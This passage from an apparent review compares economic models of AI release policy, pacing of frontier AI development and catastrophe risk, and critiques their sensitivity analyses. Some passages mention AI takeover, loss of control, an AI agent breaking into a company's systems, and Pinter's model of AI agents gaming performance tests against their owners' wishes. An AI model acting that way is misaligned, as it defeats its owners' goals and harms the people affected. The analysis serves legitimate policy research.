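In Commey's model, a laboratory that already has the AI system chooses one of four policies. Under controlled access, people use the system through the laboratory's servers, where the laboratory can monitor them and cut them off. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the system early, and the laboratory publishes the weights up to two years later. The other two policies publish the weights at once. Safeguarded open weights come with default refusals, which a skilled user can remove but a casual one may not. Minimally restricted weights come with few such defaults. Under all three policies that publish the weights, the laboratory can still keep its training code and data private, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls most such models "open-weight" rather than "open source".

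Withholding a model makes people safer if it delays attackers more than defenders, but Commey argues that it may delay defenders more. A state agency or criminal group can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model, while a small water company probably can't. In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute after 12.6 months on average, and defenders need 17 months. Commey gives an example from July 2026, when an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commercial models refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack code, so the company used a model running on its own machines. The case shows that controls can delay defenders, but not how often this happens.

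The welfare function is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · (b − H) dt − I

where b is the yearly benefit of a policy, H is the yearly harm and I is a one-time loss that nobody can reverse. The harm H has two parts. One grows with the gap between what sophisticated adversaries and defenders can do, and a wide gap costs disproportionately more than a narrow one. The other is misuse by opportunists, who mostly become active when a model is freely available. (Commey uses γ for the curvature of harm. Benefits add to welfare in a straight line, so the model has no curvature of utility.)

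If benefits and harms stay the same every year, the formula becomes (b − H)/ρ − I. For safeguarded open weights, the baseline benefit b is 0.34 a year and the harm H is 0.596, of which 0.236 is opportunistic misuse. With a discount rate ρ of 35% a year and a one-time loss I of 0.38, welfare is −0.256/0.35 − 0.38, or −1.112.

The results for the four policies are:

| Policy | Benefit per year | One-time loss | Welfare |
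|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years, then safeguarded weights | 0.17, then 0.34 | 0.38 on publication | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights | 0.34 | 0.38 | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | 0.08 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.40 | 0.52 | −1.955 |

Commey labels every input as illustrative. The units are also arbitrary, so only the differences between policies matter, and the negative totals don't mean that the AI system does more harm than good.

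The units can still be compared with one another. An irreversible loss of 0.38 equals about 13 months of the benefits from safeguarded weights. That is a serious loss, but it is tiny compared with the losses in the models of human extinction. Commey notes that the model ranks policies under an assumed loss for the worst outcomes and doesn't estimate the actual loss from a catastrophe.

### A narrow lead

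The defender-first window beats immediate publication by only 0.045, less than the assumed penalty for six months' delay. A window of 1.72 years gives the selected defenders a 72% chance of putting protection in place before sophisticated adversaries catch up. It also postpones the irreversible loss, and at a discount rate of 35% that postponement is worth 0.172. The delay penalty is 0.10 a year, which also comes to 0.172 over the window, so the two effects happen to cancel. The lead of 0.045 comes from lower harm during the window, minus the benefits the public misses while it waits.

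The lead is so small that a modest change to a single input can reverse the order. The next table gives each input's break-even value from Commey's equations, with all other inputs at the baseline. The last column gives the range Commey uses in the main sensitivity analysis.

| Input | Baseline | Safeguarded weights overtake the window if it is | Range tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible loss from safeguarded weights | 0.38 | Below 0.27 | 0.15–0.65 |
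| Cost of delay, per year of window | 0.10 | Above 0.13 | 0.03–0.20 |
| Opportunistic misuse per year, without safeguards | 0.62 | Below 0.51 | 0.10–1.40 |
| Extra benefits over controlled access, as a multiple of the baseline | 1 | Above 1.22 | 0.40–1.60 |
| Average time for adversaries to find a substitute | 12.6 months | Below 9.2 months | 3.3 months to 9.5 years |
| Discount rate | 35% | Below 22% | Not tested |

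Evaluations cited by Commey provide some evidence on how long adversaries need. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If adversaries could wait for the next open model, they would need less than nine months, and immediate publication would do better than the window.

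Commey warns against reading the lag that way, because having a comparable model is only one step towards a working attack. Hardware requirements can also delay people. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommended at least 64 specialised chips to run that model. But an adversary who steals weights doesn't have to wait for a public release. Commey lists the adversaries' waiting time among six quantities that nobody has measured, along with the time defenders need to turn access into working protection and the harm from attackers who act only because a model is public.

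### Spreading 2,048 points over thirteen inputs

Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that matter. Trying every combination can take too many runs, since even three values for each of thirteen inputs would require about 1.6 million. A space-filling design uses far fewer runs and spreads them evenly over the range of possible inputs. Each run, or point, is one complete set of input values.

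Commey chooses the points with a fixed rule called a Halton sequence. For an input that ranges from 0 to 1, the sequence might begin 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, with each new value falling in a gap left by the earlier ones. For the next input the rule divides the range into thirds, then ninths, and for later inputs into fifths, sevenths and so on. As *Gain coefficients for scrambled Halton points* (2023) explains, dividing by two makes the points alternate between the lower and upper halves of the range, so each half always has nearly the same number. Independent random draws, like those in Jones's simulation of safety spending, leave clusters and gaps by chance.

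It is harder to spread points evenly when there are many inputs. A standard Halton sequence divides the range of the thirteenth input into 41 parts, and if there are too few points, their values for such inputs can line up in unwanted patterns. A modeller can reduce the problem by putting the most important inputs first.

At each of 2,048 points, Commey calculates the welfare of all four policies and records the winner:

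| Policy | Share of points where it wins |
|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% |

The window wins at the baseline but at fewer than a third of the points. One of the most influential inputs is the benefit scale, which multiplies the extra yearly benefits that each policy has over controlled access. Controlled access wins at 31.5% of points at the low end of this scale and 6.5% at the high end. Varying the scale tests the benefit-harm ratio because it changes the benefits society loses by withholding the weights, but not the harms.

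An earlier version of the paper varied eleven inputs and had no benefit scale. It fixed the irreversible loss from minimally restricted weights at 0.52, so safeguarded weights caused the larger irreversible loss at some points. The later version corrects this by varying the gap between the two losses and keeping it at or above zero. These changes moved no policy's share by more than 2.4 percentage points.

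The earlier version also reports how other inputs affect which policy is best. Controlled access was best at 0.8% of points in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and at 38.4% in the quarter with the most. The share of points where safeguarded weights were best rose from 27.8% to 59.0% as the contribution of many independent defenders grew. The median gap between the best and second-best policies was 0.233, about five times the gap at the baseline, so the choice was less close at most points than at the baseline.

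### How the ranges change the result

Commey repeats the scan with narrower and wider ranges around the same baseline. For example, yearly opportunistic misuse runs from 0.25 to 1.10 in the narrow version, 0.10 to 1.40 in the main one and 0 to 1.80 in the wide one. Controlled access wins at 7.7% of points with the narrow ranges and 32.3% with the wide ones, although the equations are the same and only the modeller's choice of ranges differs.

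The equations help explain the increase. With every other input at the baseline, controlled access is the best policy only if opportunistic misuse exceeds about 1.43 a year. The narrow and main ranges end below that value, while the wide range extends well past it. The wide version also includes safeguards that deter only 10% of opportunistic misuse and adversaries who take many years to find a substitute, both of which favour controlled access. Minimally restricted weights also gain from wider ranges, because these include cases with no misuse. In the earlier version, their share rose from 0.6% to 16.6%.

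Changing the ranges moves the share for controlled access by almost 25 percentage points. This effect is much larger than the sampling problem that a space-filling design solves. With 2,048 random draws, chance would typically move a share by about one point. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) describes the general problem of choosing ranges and repeats a recommendation to run "a sensitivity analysis of the sensitivity analysis", using ranges from earlier studies. Commey's three scans are a simple version of such an analysis.

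A conclusion can hold despite such changes. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) tested DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate, under 19 sets of assumptions about how uncertain its inputs were. The climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide was the most important input under all 19. In Commey's scans, the claim that each policy can be best for some parameter values also holds. But this was likely from the start, because Commey chose the ranges to include values on both sides of the main break-even points.

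For the same reason, the 18.3% for controlled access is the share of scanned parameter combinations in which withholding the model comes out best, not the probability that withholding it is right. Like the simulations by Jones and by Bova and colleagues, the scan gives equal weight to equal parts of every range, so misuse of 1.3 counts as much as misuse of 0.6, though no evidence supports that weighting.

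The scan also combines the inputs as if they were unrelated, but a more capable AI system would probably increase the benefits, the misuse and the irreversible loss together. A new foreign model could also shorten the wait for both adversaries and defenders. The probability that controlled access is the best option could therefore be well above its share of the box if the input values that favour it tend to occur together, or well below if they rarely do.

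The shares are more useful for deciding what to measure. If a laboratory learned only that opportunistic misuse would be very low, it could almost rule out controlled access within the main ranges. A more exact estimate of an input that hardly affects which option wins would help much less.

### The discount rate that stayed fixed

The discount rate isn't among the thirteen inputs, and Commey acknowledges that it stays at 35% in every scan. The appendices contain further welfare comparisons, derivations and the input ranges, but no separate test of the discount rate.

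The discount rate ρ matters here because a one-time loss of I has the same present value as a loss of ρ·I every year forever. Commey applies this to a case where a hostile state already has an equivalent AI system. Publishing safeguarded weights is then better than controlled access if the yearly gain exceeds ρ times the extra one-time loss. For an extra loss of 0.38, the yearly gain has to exceed 0.133 at a discount rate of 35%, but only 0.013 at 3.5%.

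Solving the full model at other discount rates, with everything else at the baseline, gives three different winners:

| Discount rate, per year | Loss of 0.38 as a yearly cost | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0.013 | Safeguarded open weights |
| 7% | 0.027 | Safeguarded open weights |
| 22% | 0.084 | Tie between safeguarded weights and the window |
| 35% | 0.133 | Defender-first window |
| 150% | 0.57 | Tie between the window and controlled access |
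| 230% | 0.87 | Controlled access |

All the official discount rates described earlier fall in the part of the table where immediate publication is best. At 3.5%, the best window has zero length. Welfare is −7.70 for safeguarded weights and −12.71 for controlled access, a gap of 5.0, compared with 0.35 at the baseline. The gap grows largely because yearly differences add up over a longer future, but the irreversible loss also counts for less relative to those differences. At a discount rate of 35%, raising that loss from 0.38 to 0.73 would give safeguarded weights the same welfare as controlled access. At 3.5%, the loss would have to reach 5.4, six times the top of the widest range in the scans.

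In this model, a lower discount rate weakens the case for avoiding permanent damage, though it would normally strengthen it. The model enters the damage as a fixed loss of 0.38 on the day the weights are published, so lowering the rate leaves that loss unchanged while raising the present value of benefits and ordinary misuse.

The small model at the start of this reference had the same problem when it held the loss from extinction fixed. If the irreversible loss represents harm that continues because copies stay in circulation, its present value should also grow as the discount rate falls. A continuing harm of 0.133 a year has a present value of 0.38 at a discount rate of 35% and 3.8 at 3.5%. With that larger loss, the defender-first window ranks first again at 3.5%, now at its maximum length of two years. Its welfare is −10.98, compared with −11.12 for immediate safeguarded release and −12.71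 for controlled access.

So a modeller who wants to vary the discount rate first has to decide what the irreversible loss consists of. The fixed amount is right if the loss comes from a single event on publication, such as an attack that does all its damage then. If the loss comes from attacks over many years, the modeller has to recalculate the amount for each discount rate.

### Can a rate of 35% be defended?

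A discount rate of 35% a year is far too high as a judgement about how much the future matters. It puts half of the total weight on the first two years and counts a harm ten years away at 3% of its size. Economic growth can't justify the rate, because the flows are already in units of welfare. The remaining reasons to discount are pure time preference, for which the median in the survey of discounting experts was 0.5%, and the chance that the flows will end.

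The second of these gives a better argument. AI systems go out of date, and a decision about today's weights may hardly matter once better ones are freely available. With an official rate such as 3.5%, the model would treat the same weights as producing the same benefits and misuse for decades, which nobody expects of a current AI system. Half of the discounted total would come from effects more than 20 years away. Part of the 35% could therefore represent obsolescence, although Commey presents all of it as an illustrative discount rate.

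A rate of 35% is plausible, judging by measurements of how fast technology loses value. Li and Hall (2016), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, estimated how quickly companies' research stops earning profits. In most American industries that relied heavily on research, the rate was above the 15% a year that economists had traditionally assumed. For computing and communications hardware, it averaged 28% in the United States and 34% in Japan. A continuous rate of 35% reduces value by about 30% a year, which is between those two averages. Fortune (2026) reports an analyst's similar estimate that AI hardware loses its economic value over about three years.

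But model weights can go out of date faster than hardware, so these figures don't establish the rate for weights. IMD, a business school, notes that the price of matching the performance of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, fell a thousandfold in three years. That is a tenfold fall each year, or a continuous rate of about 230% a year. In Commey's model, a discount rate that high would make controlled access the best policy, because the flows would fade before they could outweigh the irreversible loss. Obsolescence therefore supports the window only if its rate falls between those that favor immediate publication and those that favor controlled access.

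When text from an old model becomes a thousand times cheaper, its seller earns less, but the text is still useful to users and to people who misuse it. Li and Hall measured private profits and left out benefits to others, which is right for valuing a company's research but omits much of what a social planner needs. Their estimates also depend on the return that companies are assumed to expect. For the American car industry, the estimated rate of obsolescence was 73% at the usual assumed return of 8.9%, but roughly 7% to 15% at a return of 1%.

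A high discount rate could also double count some of the weights' loss of value. Weights lose value partly because adversaries and defenders can get substitutes elsewhere, and Commey's model already includes the time that takes. The duplication would be only partial, because the model also treats differences between policies in benefits, misuse and the number of defenders as permanent, when they should fade as the weights go out of date.

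The remaining difficulty is that a rate based on obsolescence doesn't obviously apply to the irreversible loss, a term Commey uses only for harm that lasts because nobody can recall the weights. Suppose the yearly benefits and harms still shrink at 35%, but the irreversible loss keeps its size and society discounts it at only 3.5%. Postponing the loss for 1.72 years then raises welfare by 0.022 instead of 0.172, while the delay's other effects still lower welfare by 0.172. The best window therefore has zero length, and the laboratory should publish safeguarded weights immediately.

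The window continues to outperform the alternatives only if the irreversible loss also shrinks as the unreleased model ages. That could happen if two-year-old weights would add little to what attackers already had by the time of publication, but not if the main danger were a capability that attackers couldn't get elsewhere.

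## Catastrophe risk taken from forecasters: the 2026 models of pacing frontier AI

Commey had to assume the size of an irreversible loss before ranking the release policies. A regulator can avoid this assumption by setting limits and looking for a policy that stays within them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies two such limits. The ceiling caps the hazard rate, here the monthly rate at which people irreversibly lose control of AI. The deadline caps how many months any stage of AI development may be delayed, because a rival could overtake a country that waits too long.

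Neither limit puts a value on catastrophe, but the model still needs an estimate of how dangerous AI is. Gan takes the main figures from the worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing AI development in the United States. These figures are the judgments of one group, which also publishes AI forecasts.

### How safety research lowers the hazard

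The model covers the takeoff, the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project estimates that a developer at full speed would complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. The developer divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable.

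The hazard rate at any moment is

h = (danger of the current model + danger of advancing) × e^(−S)

The danger of the current model builds up for every month that people use it. The danger of advancing depends on how much more capable the next models are, and slower progress only spreads it over more months. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard from every later model. Delay therefore helps mainly because safety knowledge grows in the extra time. (Gan writes λ for the hazard rate and uses ρ and γ for other quantities.)

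Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% therefore corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. Three quarters of that total falls in the last three months of the takeoff, when the AI models are strongest.

### What a month's pause is worth

At full speed, the developer puts 5% of its computing power into safety research. This adds 0.086 to S each month, which removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Pausing for a month gains that protection but leaves the current model in use for a month longer, so

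value of a month = mA − w

where m is the monthly growth of safety knowledge, A is the total hazard still ahead and w is the hazard of standing still. At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. Later months of a pause remove less, because less hazard remains. If the developer then repeats its original path, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the total hazard to 0.511 and the probability of catastrophe to 40%.

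The later a pause starts, the less it helps, and from month 15.9 it does more harm than good, because by then the current model is dangerous and little hazard lies ahead. Bostrom derived his launch dates from a similar comparison, in which waiting meant more deaths from other causes.

The value of the first month rises to 0.255 if the developer moves the computing power for capability research to safety research during the pause. A 12-month pause of this kind leaves a 15% risk if it starts immediately. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best pause starts in month 9.2 and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

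### Keeping both promises

Gan sets the deadline at 12 months and the ceiling at 4.92% a month for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, merely using the final model would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. (A rate above 1 is possible because the hazard acts continuously. At 2.82, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be 94%.)

To meet the ceiling, S must reach the logarithm of 57, which is 4.05. If the developer put all its computing power into safety, S would grow by 0.236 a month and reach that level in 17.2 months. Full-speed development plus the permitted delay takes 30 months. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the limit on delay.

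A real policy needs somewhat more than 57%, because the developer must also improve its models. In Gan's policy, the developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows its original path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so repeating the path takes 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. It is an open question whether another policy could succeed between 57% and 69%.

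Under this policy, customers receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of the services' five-year value. If safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work, an 8% risk of catastrophe remains. If it is as productive as Gan assumes, a less strict version with 7.5 months of initial learning also meets both guarantees. Customers then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the risk is again 8%, compared with 2% under the strict version.

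### Where the weighting comes back

With these two limits, Gan avoids the parameters that caused the most trouble in the models of extinction: the value of life, the number of future people and the zero point for utility. The model does discount AI services at 3% a year and value them by their square root (γ = 0.5), but neither choice affects the loss from catastrophe.

A regulator still has to choose the ceiling. The AI Futures Project gives 1% a month per company as an example. With three companies, that allows about a 30% chance of catastrophe in a year, while Growiec and Prettner's planner would refuse a one-off risk above 0.28%. Someone who accepts the 1% ceiling must therefore value continued AI development much more, relative to survival, than that planner does.

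Gan set his own ceiling, about 1.6% per company, so that a developer who slows down just enough to obey it finishes exactly 12 months late at the assumed productivity. The ceiling therefore comes from the deadline, not from a judgment about acceptable risk. The deadline also implies a weighting of delay against safety, since it treats a 12-month delay as acceptable and a 13-month delay as a failure, regardless of how the extra month would affect safety.

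The choice between policies again depends on the benefit-harm ratio. At the assumed productivity, moving from the looser version to the strict one gives up about 9% of five-year services and lowers the risk of catastrophe by six percentage points. That is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is worse than losing about one and a half times all five years of services. The time horizon matters too, because over two years customers lose all of the services under the strict version and about half under the looser one.

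A monthly ceiling is also a weak limit on total risk. A hazard of 4.92% a month adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months. Slowing down to obey the ceiling can even increase the total. Suppose safety research is half as productive as assumed. If the modeller keeps the full-speed risk at 75%, a developer who slows down to obey the ceiling is exposed for so many extra months that the risk rises to 82%. If the modeller instead keeps the underlying dangers fixed, the full-speed risk rises to 94%, and the ceiling lowers it to 88%.

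### Which results repeat the inputs

Three companion papers by Gan (2026) apply the same takeoff model to other questions. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines how long two rival countries could sustain a joint pause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares three competing companies with a common limit on research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research.

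The papers are unusually open about their calibration. Those on agreements and racing each include a table that labels the status of every number:

| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Imposed targets | Takeoff of 18 months; 75% risk at full speed; 40% risk under a safety regime |
| Assumed inputs | Computing power doubles every six months; half the hazard comes from models in use |
| Fitted parameters | Safety research adds 0.086 to S per month |
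| Implications | A rival country six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's advances |

The 40% target is the AI Futures Project's judgment about a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan instead applies the figure to a 12-month pause at the start, during which computing power stops growing, and sets the productivity of safety research so that this pause leaves a 40% risk. The model's result that a year's pause lowers the risk from 75% to 40% therefore only repeats the target, and the value of 0.117 for the first month is the same judgment in other units.

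Similarly, in the racing paper, the three companies take 18 months and run a 75% risk because Gan fitted the strength of competition so that they would put half their computing power into research. Gan also warns that this target largely determines one of the paper's headline results, that competition for the market accounts for 94% of the extra incentive to race.

The result for a common limit isn't built in this way. If one rule set every company's research share to maximize their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would be 6%. That payoff includes only the companies' own gains and losses, so counting harm to everyone else would favour even slower development. A company that adopted the same limit alone would lower the risk only to 57%, because its rivals would keep racing. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on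 safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model companies still have an incentive to race.

The thresholds of 57% and 69% are also more than restatements, but they depend heavily on the 40% target. If the ceiling stays at 4.92% and the full-speed risk at 75%, Gan's equations imply that the policy of learning first would fail, even at the fitted productivity, had the AI Futures Project's figure been above 53% instead of 40%. Above 59%, no rule could keep both promises. Whether the central promise is feasible therefore depends on a judgment about one regulatory regime that Gan applied to another.

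The paper on agreements needs explicit weights as well. Computing power keeps growing during a joint pause, so a country that cheats later could catch up sooner. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 after two years, so detecting cheating in time takes more monitoring. Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and the extra value of strategic control at 4 for each country, and states that there is no evidence to guide either choice. With these values, both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

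### Longer and shorter takeoffs

Gan repeats the main calculations with a takeoff of 36 months, refitting the model to the same risk targets:

| Result | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on hazard, per month | 4.92% | 3.58% |
| Productivity below which no rule keeps both promises | 57% | 50% |
| Productivity at which learning first works | 69% | 59% |
| Five-year services lost under the strict version | 13% | 43% |
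| Risk under a common limit on research | 6% | 4% |
| Last month in which a joint pause is supportable | 18.9 | 19.1 |
| Risk with a 36-month joint pause | 2.3% | 10.3% |

Most comparisons keep their direction, though the cost to customers more than triples because they now wait until month 48. One comparison in the main paper changes sign. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, obeying the ceiling by slowing down raises the risk by 6.6 percentage points in the short takeoff but lowers it by 0.3 points in the long one.

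Gan cites AI Futures Project forecasts of shorter takeoffs, with medians between 9 and 18 months. In the racing paper's model, if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes the three companies settle on putting half their computing power into research. Each month at a given level of capability is then so dangerous that a company does better by either rushing through or slowing almost to a stop.

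### How unusual is a 75% risk?

Most other estimates of the danger are far lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, and a 2022 estimate from the group Samotsvety Forecasting of a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. The extinction estimates mentioned earlier are lower still, at about 3% from Metaculus users and 0.38% from superforecasters, who have strong records on shorter-term questions.

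The superforecasters' figure is less than a tenth of the researchers' lowest median. But skilled forecasters also disagree with each other, and the Samotsvety group's estimate is 66 times the superforecasters'. Part of that gap may come from differences between the questions, because people could survive an AI takeover. Lashkari's warning that wording can shift survey answers applies here too. Nobody, including these groups, has a record of forecasting such events accurately.

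Unlike the other estimates, the 75% is also conditional on a full-speed takeoff. Gan notes that it should therefore be higher than an estimate that also covers worlds with a slower takeoff or none. But this explains the gap only if a full-speed takeoff is very unlikely. Someone who accepts the 75% and puts the overall risk at 5% must give a full-speed takeoff a probability of at most 6.7%. For an overall risk of 0.38%, the limit is about 0.5%.

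Gan reruns the main model at 25%, 10% and 5% and gets the same thresholds of 57% and 69% each time. This looks like strong robustness, but it follows from how Gan sets the ceiling, which falls in proportion to the danger. The last two columns below show what the same equations give if the regulator keeps the original ceiling:

| Full-speed risk | Gan's ceiling, per month | No rule works below, ceiling fixed at 4.92% | Learning first works from, ceiling fixed at 4.92% |
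|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.92% | 57% | 69% |
| 25% | 1.02% | 35% | 46% |
| 10% | 0.37% | 21% | 32% |
| 5% | 0.18% | 11% | 21% |

If the ceiling represents a fixed amount of acceptable risk, the forecast matters a great deal. A regulator who believes the researchers' medians could promise the same ceiling even if safety research were much less productive.

The forecast changes some results in the companion papers but not others. In the racing paper, a common limit still leaves less risk than racing, but lowering the full-speed risk to 25% shrinks the gap in risk from 69 percentage points to 21. Competition for the market then explains 44% of the gap on average, down from 65%, and the companies' neglect of the risk they impose on each other becomes the larger cause.

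In Gan's paper on safety funding, the main answer doesn't depend on the assumed catastrophe risk. Customers should give up computing power for safety if they would get more than about 63.5% of the total once the takeoff ends. Otherwise, capability research should contribute too. Under the paper's standard limit on lost services, safety work using customers' computing power lowers a 75% risk to 51% and a 25% risk to 14%.

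The joint pause is the most fragile result. Its date of month 18.9 is based on lower risks than the takeoff model produces. With the model's own risks, a race is so dangerous that the leading country would at first rather keep waiting than resume development in response to cheating. That threat becomes believable only in month 6.1, and an agreement can be sustained only from then until month 10.4. At a full-speed risk of 25%, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

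### Asking language models for the numbers

Economists can also ask AI systems for parameter values. Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements tries this in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. In the model, AI agents working for firms divide their capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the real problem. As they divert more capacity, a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output becomes more likely.

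Two forces determine how much the agents divert. When agents do less useful work, firms want less labour. The supply of workers is fixed, so wages fall and each remaining unit of useful AI work earns more profit. This discourages diversion, because the agents care partly about profit. But a higher risk of a common loss lowers the expected profit from useful work without changing the agents' test scores, which encourages diversion. The same economy can therefore have two stable outcomes, one with little diversion and one with a lot. The parameters determine whether the high-diversion outcome exists and how harmful it is.

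Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible scenarios and parameter ranges for a simplified one-sector economy. Their central values give a single outcome, with fairly little diversion and almost no extra diversion caused by the common risk. Adverse scenarios can lead to much greater losses. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and warns that identifying AI preferences or the risk of misalignment would take careful econometric work. Pinter considers it useful for making the economic model's quantitative assumptions more explicit.

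Agreement among language models is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent measurements, because the models learn from much of the same published writing, including expert forecasts. In this exercise, AI systems estimate how far AI agents would depart from their owners' wishes, which is the behaviour in doubt. Averaging the suggested values could also hide the main danger in this model, because an economy with average parameters may have only the good outcome even if some plausible combinations also allow the bad one.

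## Tests of whether a policy ranking holds

Most tests of a model can miss a bad outcome, as averaging could in Pinter's exercise, because each covers only some combinations of inputs. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, also warn that modellers confuse two kinds of test. Uncertainty analysis measures how uncertain a model's result is, while sensitivity analysis, in their narrower sense, attributes that uncertainty to particular inputs. A regulator mainly wants to know whether a different policy would come out best. A very small change in the result can be enough for that to happen, though the same policy may stay best even when the result is very uncertain.

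### Changing one input at a time

The most common test keeps every input at its baseline except one, moves that one to each end of its range, and then does the same for the next input. In the small model from the opening section, a rule costs 2% of a year's consumption for two years and makes a catastrophe less likely. The baseline has a discount rate of ρ = 2% and a loss of L = 100 years' consumption, ten years away. The test gives these break-even cuts in risk:

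| Input moved | Break-even at the low end | Break-even at the high end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ from 1% to 7%, harm in 10 years | 0.044% | 0.075% | 1.7-fold |
| L from 20 to 1,000, harm in 10 years | 0.24% | 0.0048% | 50-fold |
| ρ from 1% to 7%, harm in 100 years | 0.11% | 41% | 380-fold |

For a harm a century away, the discount rate affects the threshold far more than L does, though L still changes it 50-fold. A modeller who ran only the cases in the top two rows would conclude that the discount rate hardly matters.

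The effect of the discount rate ρ depends on the delay t, and vice versa. From the baseline, raising ρ to 7% multiplies the threshold by 1.6, and moving the catastrophe to year 100 multiplies it by 6. Making both changes multiplies it by about 855, rather than the 9.5 or so expected if the effects were separate, because ρ and t are multiplied together in the exponent of e^(ρt). Tests that change one input at a time miss this interaction.

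*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* gives a geometric argument against such tests. If each input's range is one side of a cube, the tests stay inside a ball that touches the cube's faces, so they never reach the cube's corners. With three inputs, the ball fills about half of the cube. With ten, it fills only 0.25% of the corresponding ten-dimensional shape. Saltelli (2016) compares the result to "a state of total blindness". That goes too far for a model as simple as this one, where readers can see from the formula that ρ multiplies t, but large simulations have no such formula.

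Still, many modellers change only one input at a time. In the published version of their review, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues found that 42% of highly cited papers failed to explore their inputs properly. In the 2017 version, they suggest several reasons for the habit. When only one input changes, the modeller knows what caused the result to change, and the model is less likely to crash. An honest test of all the inputs together may also show that a policy could bring either large gains or large losses, which the client may not want to hear.

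### Fourteen checks on one random seed

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulates 300 companies that decide whether to use AI and whether to insure against its failures. A language model makes each company's decisions, and the simulation runs for 300 days with and without an insurance market. Yuan and colleagues repeat this comparison with three random seeds, the numbers that fix a simulation's chance events. On average, insurance raised the share of companies using AI from 75.0% to 84.4% and cut bankruptcies from 4.3 to 1.3. It also raised total capital, the paper's measure of welfare, by two points on an index that starts at 100. Total capital adds up the money of the companies, insurers and AI vendors, so it leaves out harm to anyone else.

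Fourteen checks tested these results by raising and lowering seven parts of the model, one change at a time. In all fourteen, insurance increased AI use by 3.9 to 12.6 percentage points and total capital by 1.0 to 2.5 index points. It reduced bankruptcies in thirteen checks and made no difference to them in the other, where insurance was more expensive.

All fourteen checks use the same seed, number 42. At that seed, insurance raised AI use by 5.9 points with the baseline inputs, compared with 13.4 and 8.9 points at the other two seeds. In thirteen of the fourteen checks the gain was above 5.9, usually whichever way the input moved:

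| Part of the model | Gain in AI use, low setting | Gain in AI use, high setting |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from AI | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| Severity of AI losses | 11.5 | 6.2 |
| Price of insurance | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Protection from insurance | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Number of links between companies | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Sensitivity to panic | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Persistence of memory | 7.8 | 9.2 |

The simulated benefit of insurance doubled both with fewer links between companies and with more. Much of this difference is more likely due to chance than to the links, since any small change may send the simulated companies down a different path. A single seed is not enough to separate chance from the effect of the input. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than their sizes, but the fourteen runs are not independent tests because they share the same companies and AI failures. The three baseline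 seeds give an average gain of 9.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 19.

The checks also couldn't detect interactions, because each one changed a single input and left the other six at the baseline. Raising only the price of insurance removed the reduction in bankruptcies at seed 42. Expensive insurance that also paid out less might have made bankruptcies more common, but no run combined the two. No run combined severe losses with high sensitivity to panic either. Changing all seven inputs at once, with two settings for each, allows 128 combinations, and the fourteen checks tested none of them.

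The tests also used narrow ranges. The productivity gain from AI, the severity of losses and the price of insurance each varied by only about 10%, even though the modellers chose the scale that converts an AI agent's mistakes into money. Five other settings stayed fixed, including the cap on payouts and the extra weight on the worst losses. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge more basic limits of the simulation. Insurers pay valid claims before anyone checks whether a company is bankrupt, and no single fault hits all the customers of one AI vendor at once. Slow payment or a shared fault could remove much of the benefit, but varying the existing inputs would not reveal this.

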